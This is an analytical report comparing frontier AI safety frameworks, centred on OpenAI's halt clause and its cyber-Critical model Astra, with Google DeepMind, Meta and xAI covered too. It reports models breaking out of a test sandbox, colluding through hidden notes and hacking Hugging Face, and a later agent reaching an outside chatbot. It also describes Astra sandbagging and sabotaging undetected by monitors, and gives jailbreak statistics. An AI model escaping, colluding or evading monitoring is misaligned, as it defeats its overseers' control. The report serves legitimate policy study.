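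The beta's written rules were stricter in this respect. A model had to score High or below after mitigation before OpenAI could develop it further, so ending a halt depended on a test result, even if the test was flawed. The beta also said that safety work could continue. Version 2 has no such exception, and it doesn't explain whether "further development" covers only the dangerous model or also its successors. The clause also doesn't mention use of the model by OpenAI's own staff.

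OpenAI did not expect the halt to take effect. In version 2, it wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. If that update had contained a Critical standard, OpenAI would not have needed to stop when a model later crossed the threshold. The halt would therefore have applied only if a model became Critical before OpenAI had set the standard. However, OpenAI only forecast the update and set no date for it.

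In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the rating under the April 2025 version, which still contained no Critical standard.

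## What did OpenAI do when a model reached the Critical threshold?

In less than four weeks, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, strengthened its safeguards, confirmed that the model was Critical and released it two days later. OpenAI paused some training and some internal use but never announced a complete halt. It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because other OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test and hacked another company.

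### The escape in July

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October. The test environment was supposed to cut the models off from the internet and from one another, but they used an internal service that supplied software components to leave each other messages as files and to reach the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

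An unreleased research model did most of this. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, a day after the service became unstable and stopped. The models had also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, and had cooperated through hidden notes for months beforehand, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

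OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing any research in which they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then decided task by task what else could resume. Astra had played no part in the escape, and OpenAI did not yet suspect that any model was Critical, so the halt clause gave it no reason to stop anything in July.

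### The warning about Astra

On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It acted without confirming that Astra was Critical, just as it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February because it could not rule out that level of capability.

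OpenAI tightened security for Astra and other highly capable models by isolating test environments, restricting access to networks and tools, and protecting the weights with stronger encryption. It paused internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring Astra wherever it acted on its own as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

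OpenAI did not mention the halt clause in this post and called the framework "a guide" for noticing new capabilities and planning how to respond. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that the framework required this, although the word in the framework is "halt".

### What OpenAI disclosed on 18 August

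Eleven days later, OpenAI revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on its scores. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Many other tasks, mainly involving Astra, were also on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research.

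Other work continued, including some of Astra's training and testing that already met the new requirements. OpenAI was also running smaller experiments to check its safeguards before resuming the largest run. According to Forlini, other research and work on customer products also continued. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "a good time to slow down". Mia Glaese, who leads safety work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

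OpenAI also described its new monitoring, in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

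This monitoring uses an estimated 20% or so as much computing power as the work it monitors, although OpenAI says the figure varies widely between tasks. The figure is not a promise, and it doesn't measure how many violations the monitors would catch, though The Next Web called it the only number anyone could hold the company to.

### What the threshold caused and what Hugging Face caused

OpenAI's explanations of the pause changed over time. On 18 August, it gave the Hugging Face incident and the warning about Astra as the reasons for its new urgency, and added that its internal research was progressing rapidly. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to secure its training systems.

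The dates support the September explanation. OpenAI did not publish when the pause began, but the announcement about Astra came only eleven days before the post of 18 August. If the pause had already lasted two full weeks by 18 August, it must have started before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, gives the clearest sequence of events. OpenAI first imposed strict controls on training and testing because of the incident. Soon afterwards, it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold and strengthened the safeguards again. The table combines these accounts.

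| Measure | When | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stop to research work in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet | From July, lifted task by task | Hugging Face |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Before 18 August | Probably Hugging Face |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both, in unknown proportion |
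| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | By 18 August | Mainly Hugging Face |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the strictest security requirements | From 7 August | Threshold |
| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, beyond training and tests | From 7 August | Threshold |
| Delay to parts of Astra's release | Until early September | Mainly the threshold |

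The threshold therefore explains the rules that applied specifically to Astra, but it probably did not trigger the best-known pause. When the warning about Astra came, OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems because of the July escape, so it could move some of the work into secure environments. Without the escape, the threshold might have led to a longer stop, or OpenAI might have settled for weaker controls because it had not yet seen its isolation fail.

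### The rating and the release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new security requirements in place. The run was not needed to finish the model OpenAI was about to release. It was for future versions of Astra, and it resumed four days before OpenAI announced that Astra itself was Critical. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack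 that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI judged that this met the threshold, although the framework requires such attacks on "many" critical systems and the post describes only a few in detail. The company could have used the word "many" to argue for a lower rating, but unlike in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it did not choose the reading that required less of it.

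In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At launch, users could use it for defensive work such as checking code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked them from using it to create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the advanced abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI therefore relied partly on controlling who could use the model, one of the three kinds of argument that its framework allows against misuse.

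### How good were the safeguards?

OpenAI identified two dangers that the safeguards had to address. A criminal might use Astra to attack well-protected systems, or Astra might attack them without anyone asking it to.

The main published figure on safeguards against criminals is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still succeeded. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because the test prompts came from AI models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were likely to do badly. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply memorised that model's methods.

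These tests measure only the model's refusals. In public use, separate classifiers also block dangerous requests, and OpenAI looks for suspicious accounts afterwards. The whole system should therefore stop more than 91.5% of attempts, but the tests don't measure how much more.

OpenAI used the July escape as the basis for a test of whether a model would take unauthorised actions. It gave models the hardest problems in a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and planted a second target in the surrounding test system that a model could break into to cheat. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol launched a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems without cheating. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on such traps.

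Astra did worse in a test with more ordinary obstacles. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces where an error message or a policy blocked them, and counted how often they looked for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that its other safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempts. Astra was a large improvement over Sol, but it still did not reliably accept restrictions.

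Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in such tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It also emphasised that models may realise they are being tested.

One result in the card counts against the safeguards. Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol did over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks rules less often than its predecessor. But chain-of-thought monitoring is one of the safeguards OpenAI added for Astra, and it was becoming less effective when OpenAI released the model.

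OpenAI published results in its 1 September post but no minimum that any of them had to reach, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 80%, or a single attack on a planted target, would have delayed the release. Stein-Perlman's objection to the High standard, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, therefore also applied to Astra at Critical.

### Did OpenAI keep its commitment?

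OpenAI had promised that if a model reached the Critical threshold, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Whether it broke that promise depends on when the promise took effect and on what counts as specifying a standard.

If the clause took effect only when a model had definitely reached the threshold, it did not bind OpenAI until around 1 September. By then the company had most of the new safeguards in place and was ready to describe them. On this reading, the mandatory halt ended as soon as it began, and OpenAI did more in August than its framework required.

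If the clause took effect on 7 August, OpenAI complied with it only on a generous reading. The company stopped work that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. This is consistent with the clause if the list of controls published on 7 August counts as a Critical standard, because the required halt would then have ended the day it began. But the list covers only the security of internal work, not safeguards against criminal users, and OpenAI did not call it a Critical standard. If the list does not count, the Astra training that continued during August was "further development" of the kind the clause prohibits.

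OpenAI came closest to publishing a Critical standard in the 1 September post, where it wrote that safeguards for models with Astra's abilities must "robustly prevent" criminals from using the models for advanced attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the models themselves. These are outcome standards without a test, the fourth grade on the five-step scale, and OpenAI published them on the day it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The framework does not require the company to publish a standard before applying it. OpenAI may have had a more detailed internal version, but outsiders could not compare it with what the company did.

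OpenAI more clearly kept another commitment, to protect a Critical model during development as well as at release. It encrypted saved copies of Astra and monitored the model's work with tools. Employees could use Astra only after it passed alignment tests, and their use was restricted for an initial period. An auditor could check these specific controls, although OpenAI chose them only after the warning.

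OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it did not do so in time. It therefore rated, safeguarded and released Astra under the April 2025 version.

### The rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework to cover training as well as release and said it intended to involve outside organisations, but it set no date. There was some doubt about who would do the work, because the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

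On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of every advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case. This would be stronger than the halt clause in one respect, because it would not depend on anyone noticing that a model had crossed a threshold. But OpenAI presented it as early guidelines and a goal to work towards, and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

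In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at each stage from training to release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It moves a model to the next stage only after a safety review, and will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standards, according to 日本時事新聞. The document describes OpenAI's practice in more detail than the framework does, but does not replace the framework.

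OpenAI had not published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The October and early November posts on its *Safety* news page include new rules for how its models should behave and the tool for stopping research work, but no framework.

### Did the halt commitment work?

One argument that the Critical threshold worked is that OpenAI gave something up when a model reached it. According to Forlini, the company had never before paused parts of its AI development in response to safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. OpenAI acted the day after it reached its conclusion, while still uncertain, and told the public. It delayed its research at what it called "great cost" and released the model with its most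 dangerous abilities restricted. By comparison, Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop anything when it met its threshold for automated research in November.

The written threshold probably made some of OpenAI's response more likely. OpenAI had described the dangerous abilities in 2025, so in August its staff did not have to argue from scratch that such a model deserved special treatment. The Astra-specific monitoring began on the day of the announcement. Employees and journalists could also cite the framework if the company did nothing.

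Sceptics can reply that OpenAI promised a halt but only partly slowed down. Without needing any outsider's agreement, it decided which work could continue, wrote the requirements for resuming, judged whether it had met them, and then judged whether the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released its first Critical model 27 days after the first warning, and had by then resumed training future versions. The hold on the largest run, which was the longest-planned and most expensive interruption, might have happened because of Hugging Face alone.

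Events after the release support parts of both arguments. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, although OpenAI had allowed only 30 minutes for deciding whether an alert was false. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers, according to 日本時事新聞.

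OpenAI had shown that it would stop again, and more broadly than in August. But the new isolation had failed about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run, and it had again stopped in response to an actual failure, not a new threshold.

The sceptics are right that OpenAI did not carry out the halt as written. Instead, it allowed work to continue only in environments that met the new controls. This rule was in some ways more sensible, because it let safety research go on, for which the written clause makes no exception, and gave engineers a concrete condition to meet. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote it after the warning, when it already had a valuable model waiting for release.

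The clause may also have no further effect in cybersecurity. If OpenAI's September requirements count as a Critical standard, OpenAI has already met the condition for ending a halt on any later model, so a successor to Astra with much greater hacking ability would not trigger another halt. The clause would still apply in biology and AI research, where OpenAI has published no such requirements.

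## What does Google DeepMind's framework require at its critical capability levels?

The framework from Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops the Gemini models, recommends a level of security for a model's weights at each critical capability level (CCL). It also requires an internal review of the other safeguards before release. Google can use weaker security than recommended if it judges that adequate, and it decides during the review which other safeguards are enough. It does not promise to halt at any threshold.

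Google published the framework in May 2024 and replaced it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The April text, version 3.1, was still the latest on Google DeepMind's website at the end of July.

### The thresholds and their security levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two kinds of threshold. A model at a critical level could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model at a "tracked" level, a category new in this version, could contribute to significant but not severe harm. The table compares this version's security levels with those in version 2.0 (2025), the first version to recommend any. The levels follow RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 (amateur attackers) to SL5 (the most capable states).

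| Threshold | A model reaches it if it... | Security, February 2025 | Security, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons (critical) | gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Cyberattacks (critical) | gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | No such threshold | SL2+ |
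| Accelerating AI research (critical) | has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automating AI research (critical) | can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| CBRN weapons (tracked) | gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm | No such threshold | None stated |
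| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None, but automated monitoring | None stated |

The wording of several thresholds changed between the two versions. Version 2.0 also had a second cyber threshold, for models that drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations.

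Google gives reasons for choosing fairly low security levels for misuse. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it expects defenders to use AI too, so it thinks stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. The first argument is weak because a capable gang could steal the weights and publish them for others to use. Google itself writes that a leak of such a model "could be highly damaging".

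SL2+ partly answers that objection. It is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, which might include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, and staff on call around the clock. RAND designed SL3 to stop much the same attackers, so Google has moved towards SL3 without adopting it. Google also defined the "plus" itself, so it can redefine it.

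Google also adopts only RAND's goals for each level, not the measures RAND lists. It points out, fairly, that RAND never meant those lists as a compliance regime. But with only goals to check against, an auditor would have to judge whether Google's controls achieve them.

### Does "recommended" bind the company?

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework does not require the security it recommends for models at critical capability levels. It treats the risk as acceptable if the weights have that security "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google says this might be the case if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it concludes that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

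The recommendations are the minimum that Google DeepMind thinks every frontier developer should apply, and it says its own security may often exceed them. It also says they will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field follows them. This is reasonable for theft, since criminals can steal the least protected of several similar models. But Google could have committed to SL2+ for itself and made only SL4, where the costs are much higher, conditional on the rest of the industry, much as Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations.

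### From levels of protection to a review

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, listed five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice up to a level at which almost no human can access the model's weights, and four levels of protection against misuse. It did not specify which levels each capability threshold required. Google planned to work that out later.

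The third of the four misuse levels came close to a measurable commitment. Google would set a target for how robust its safeguards had to be, aimed at keeping the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount", and would deploy the model only after testers had shown that the safeguards met the target. However, Google had not yet chosen any figure. At the highest level, safeguards would prevent access to the dangerous ability altogether, which Google called an open research problem.

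When Google matched security levels to thresholds in February 2025, it replaced the misuse levels with a single process for every threshold. It explained that the process came from the third level and would extend naturally to dangers that call for complete prevention. The target did not survive the change. Under version 3.1, the process has three stages:

1. Google develops safeguards, which may include training the model to refuse, monitoring, checking users' identities and paying outsiders to report jailbreaks. It tests them and assesses the risk that remains. If the model has reached a critical level, it also writes a safety case.
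2. An "appropriate governance function" within Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. No external deployment of the model may take place until it has done so.
3. After release, Google may revise its assessment as it learns of incidents, and material changes to a safety case go back for review.

The bar on release in the second stage is the framework's firmest commitment. Version 2.0 applied it only to "general availability" releases, meaning public releases without significant restrictions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, extended it to external deployments generally. Google DeepMind may skip the capability assessment for small trials with trusted testers, but only if the reviewers would still accept the risk if the model had reached a threshold.

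The standard the reviewers apply is much less definite. They ask whether Google has reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". This is the fourth grade on the five-step scale, because it specifies an outcome but no test for it. The reviewers may consider how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rivals' models can do. Google admits that its judgements will often be partly subjective because the science is immature. It also says it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, since it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate.

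### The alarm before the threshold

Google's response is supposed to begin before a model reaches a critical level. Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test for particular dangerous abilities, and sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below the critical level. A model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the critical level before Google next assesses it.

In 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning at least that far before reaching the critical level. Version 3.1 of the framework has no such schedule. Google must make a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again for a later version if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Alert thresholds may now draw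 on expert opinion and other information as well as test scores. The new approach may be more realistic, but without a fixed schedule outsiders can't tell when a test is overdue.

Once a model sets off the alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on the safeguards already described. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. This can be sensible, because an alert that is always on gives no warning. But Google both sets the threshold and decides whether an alert was false, and the framework does not require it to publish the plan or the new threshold.

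### AI research, misalignment and internal use

The threshold for accelerating AI research has become less precise with each rewrite. In 2024, the example was a model that could make algorithmic progress three times as fast. In February 2025, it was AI progress at twice the rate of 2020–2024. Since September 2025, the threshold has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure. Anthropic's definition is also open to dispute, but it specifies a doubling.

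At the research thresholds, Google recommends SL3 or SL4 and applies the same review, but extends it to "high-risk" internal deployments, in which employees use a model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as building Google's security systems or automating AI research. Version 3.0 covered "large scale" internal use instead. The new test suits the danger better, because a small team could do great damage with a model that has access to critical systems.

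Google's treatment of misalignment has changed more often. Version 2.0 described two levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the lower level, a model might undermine human control unless it was monitored, and Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, monitoring could no longer rule out the danger, and Google proposed only more research. It said a developer should be able to argue either that the model is incapable of substantially undermining human control or that tests have shown the monitoring would catch any attempt to do so.

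In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers made an argument of the first type for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reasoned in part that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the best humans and aware of its situation.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called this section "illustrative only" and gave no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 turned the lower level into an actual threshold, the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google must now periodically assess the risk from such a model, including from internal use, and add safeguards such as monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable. Version 3.1 dropped the higher level, so the framework has a response for a model that might escape basic oversight but no longer mentions a model that monitoring cannot catch. It also classes a possible loss of human control as a threat of "significant"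 rather than "severe" harm, which is odd given how Google describes the danger.

For the misuse thresholds, Google requires no review of internal use. It considers insider misuse covered by ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions. Google defines internal deployment as releasing a model to employees for use, so a test of an unreleased model might not count. If it doesn't, the review of internal deployment would not have covered a test like the one from which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026.

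### If the safeguards are not ready

Over successive versions of the framework, Google has weakened its commitment to pause development or deployment. In 2024, it wrote that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". This allowed Google to run more precise tests, for example, instead of pausing, but the aim was to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its response plan "may involve" a hold until it could apply adequate safeguards. Since September 2025, the framework has not mentioned a hold.

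The rule against releasing an unapproved model remains. Version 3.1 also implies a limit on development, because its security condition applies to further training as well as release. A model with inadequate security therefore does not meet Google's criteria for continuing development, but the framework does not say that Google would then stop. Google can also meet the condition by judging its existing security adequate. Safeguards against misuse are not a condition for further development.

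Google made a stronger promise when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. It agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The framework does not explain how Google would carry this out or who would decide.

### What other developers do

In version 2.0, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September 2025 but added comparisons with rivals to its criteria for accepting risk. Version 3.1 allows Google to match its rivals' security. It also lets reviewers of a release consider whether a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, because Google's model would then add little risk.

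The logic is sound up to a point, since a terrorist who can already use one unprotected model gains little from another. However, Google can use the comparison more freely than OpenAI can use its marginal-risk clause, or than Anthropic could use its own in 2025. Unlike those two companies, Google does not have to announce anything, and its security only has to match its rivals'. If several developers had rules like Google's, each could justify its own security by citing the others', and none would have to improve.

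### Alerts and findings for Gemini

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google said its mitigations remained in place.

The system worked as designed, in that the alert came before the model reached the threshold. But outsiders can learn little from an alert. Two successive models triggered it without reaching the critical level, which might mean that Google sets its alerts cautiously or that the critical level, as written, is hard to reach. No score corresponds to "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale." Google's statement also doesn't specify which safeguards it would add if the next model crossed the threshold.

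Google DeepMind's framework permits staged releases, since reviewers weigh the scope of a release, but no threshold requires them. Google released its next generation, Gemini 4, in stages. Cyber defenders got Gemini 4 Carbon first, on 29 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Twelve days later, Google announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Staged access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.

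Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. If that is right, Google was below its acceleration threshold a month before Anthropic announced that it had met its own. The companies may really differ, but their thresholds differ too. Google no longer has a figure for "substantially", so nobody outside can say how much acceleration it would have accepted before recommending SL3.

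### Criticism and Google's reasons

The most detailed criticism of the current version is *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity. The author thinks the update improves the framework overall and particularly welcomes the tracked levels and SL2+. But they object that Google doesn't explain how a "significant" CBRN risk differs from a "severe" one, even though this is the only difference between the two CBRN thresholds. They also find the stealth threshold vague, and think it is arguably the most important one to get right.

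Their other objections concern accountability. Google promises to involve outside experts "as needed", without specifying when, in what role or with what information, whereas Anthropic has committed to outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. Version 3.1's governance section says only that Google has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns. It does not specify who may block a release or what happens if Google's own teams disagree.

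The framework used to be clearer about who approves a response plan. Version 2.0 named three bodies that might do so: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced them with an unnamed "governance function". Who approves the plan matters more here than it would in a framework with fixed safeguards, because approval is the one step that Google cannot skip.

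Google does more outside testing than its framework requires. Its October report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external tests for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But Google could stop commissioning such tests without breaking its framework, and the testers have no say in the approval.

Google argues in the framework that protections against misuse have to be "iterative and flexible" because each danger and each use of a model is different, and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". This explains why the framework does not list filters or fix a refusal rate for every threshold years ahead, but not why Google dropped the idea of setting a target before each release and testing against it, even though the company would still have been free to choose both the safeguards and the target.

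## How specific are the responses of the other developers?

Most of the other developers promise to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough, but few specify what counts as good enough. Meta and xAI have published numbers, though Meta calls its numbers illustrative and xAI has since withdrawn its own. Microsoft and two much smaller companies, G42 and Magic, make the plainest promises to stop work.

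### Meta's critical tier

Meta's first framework included a clear commitment to halt. Meta wrote in 2025 that if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development". The measure at the high threshold was "Do not release". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which METR compares twelve frameworks and quotes their main clauses, records the old security rules, under which Meta would limit access to a core research team at high risk and to a small number of experts at critical risk.

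Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that text on 7 April 2026. The measure is now "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical threshold and "Deploy with mitigations" at the high threshold.

The substance changed less than these labels suggest. The old rules also let Meta release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk, and resume work on a critical one once it had "identified" adequate mitigations. The new text is stricter about critical models, which Meta will continue developing only if safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated" and bring the risk down to moderate. The definition of a critical model is also broader. A model used to count as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could have argued that a model was not critical because a rival's gave the same help. The main test is now whether the model could "substantially contribute".

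Other parts did become weaker. The summary table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the condition in the body of the document, and Meta could cite either one in a dispute. Meta also replaced the limits on who may see the weights with "heightened access controls". At the critical threshold, it must apply these only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it kept from the old version. The high threshold has no such qualification, so the security promise is looser for the more dangerous model. Meta promises to justify each update in its change log, but it gives no reason there for dropping "Stop".

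Meta is more exact about tests than most developers. It first gives a model simple hacking exercises and measures "pass@10", the probability of solving an exercise at least once in ten tries. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not deploy it as planned until it has run harder tests. This threshold is sensitive because, if the tries are independent, a model can reach it with only about a 13% chance of success on each one (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). To be rated high-risk after the harder tests, a model might have to break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard defences.

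Meta also publishes targets for its safeguards. In its example for biological weapons, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. Few frameworks give figures like these. The 40% target is low, however, and its wording allows two readings. If it applies to each jailbreak separately, a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests that used one. If 40% of requests must withstand every jailbreak in the set, the target is considerably stricter. Meta may also change the figures. On the five-step scale, the clause falls between an outcome standard with a test (grade 3) and one without (grade 4).

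Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk rating, and either of them may ask for more safeguards or approve a release. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director and all testing and mitigation, so the people making the decision are responsible for the work under review.

### xAI's numbers, and their removal

In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) put off choosing its targets for misuse to "a future version" of the policy. The version it adopted in August set two targets, and the version of 30 December kept both (xAI, 2025). To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

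An outsider could at least have asked whether a model met these conditions. The biology and chemistry target was more useful because xAI also described which steps towards a weapon its filters should block, such as evading controls on restricted supplies. But xAI did not specify whether the test questions would include jailbreak attempts.

The MASK target was precise but much weaker. ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the test "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The target was lenient even as a measure of honesty, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. xAI also left itself an exception, because the expected benefits of a release might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

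The current version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, drops both targets. xAI (2026) promises to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", which is almost word for word a measure in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI refers to "risk tiers" and "safety margins" but does not publish them. If the risks are too high, xAI "may" restrict who gets the model's full abilities, add controls for some kinds of user, or assess the risks again. Its promise on misuse has therefore dropped from grade 3 to grade 4. xAI also does not specify who makes the decision.

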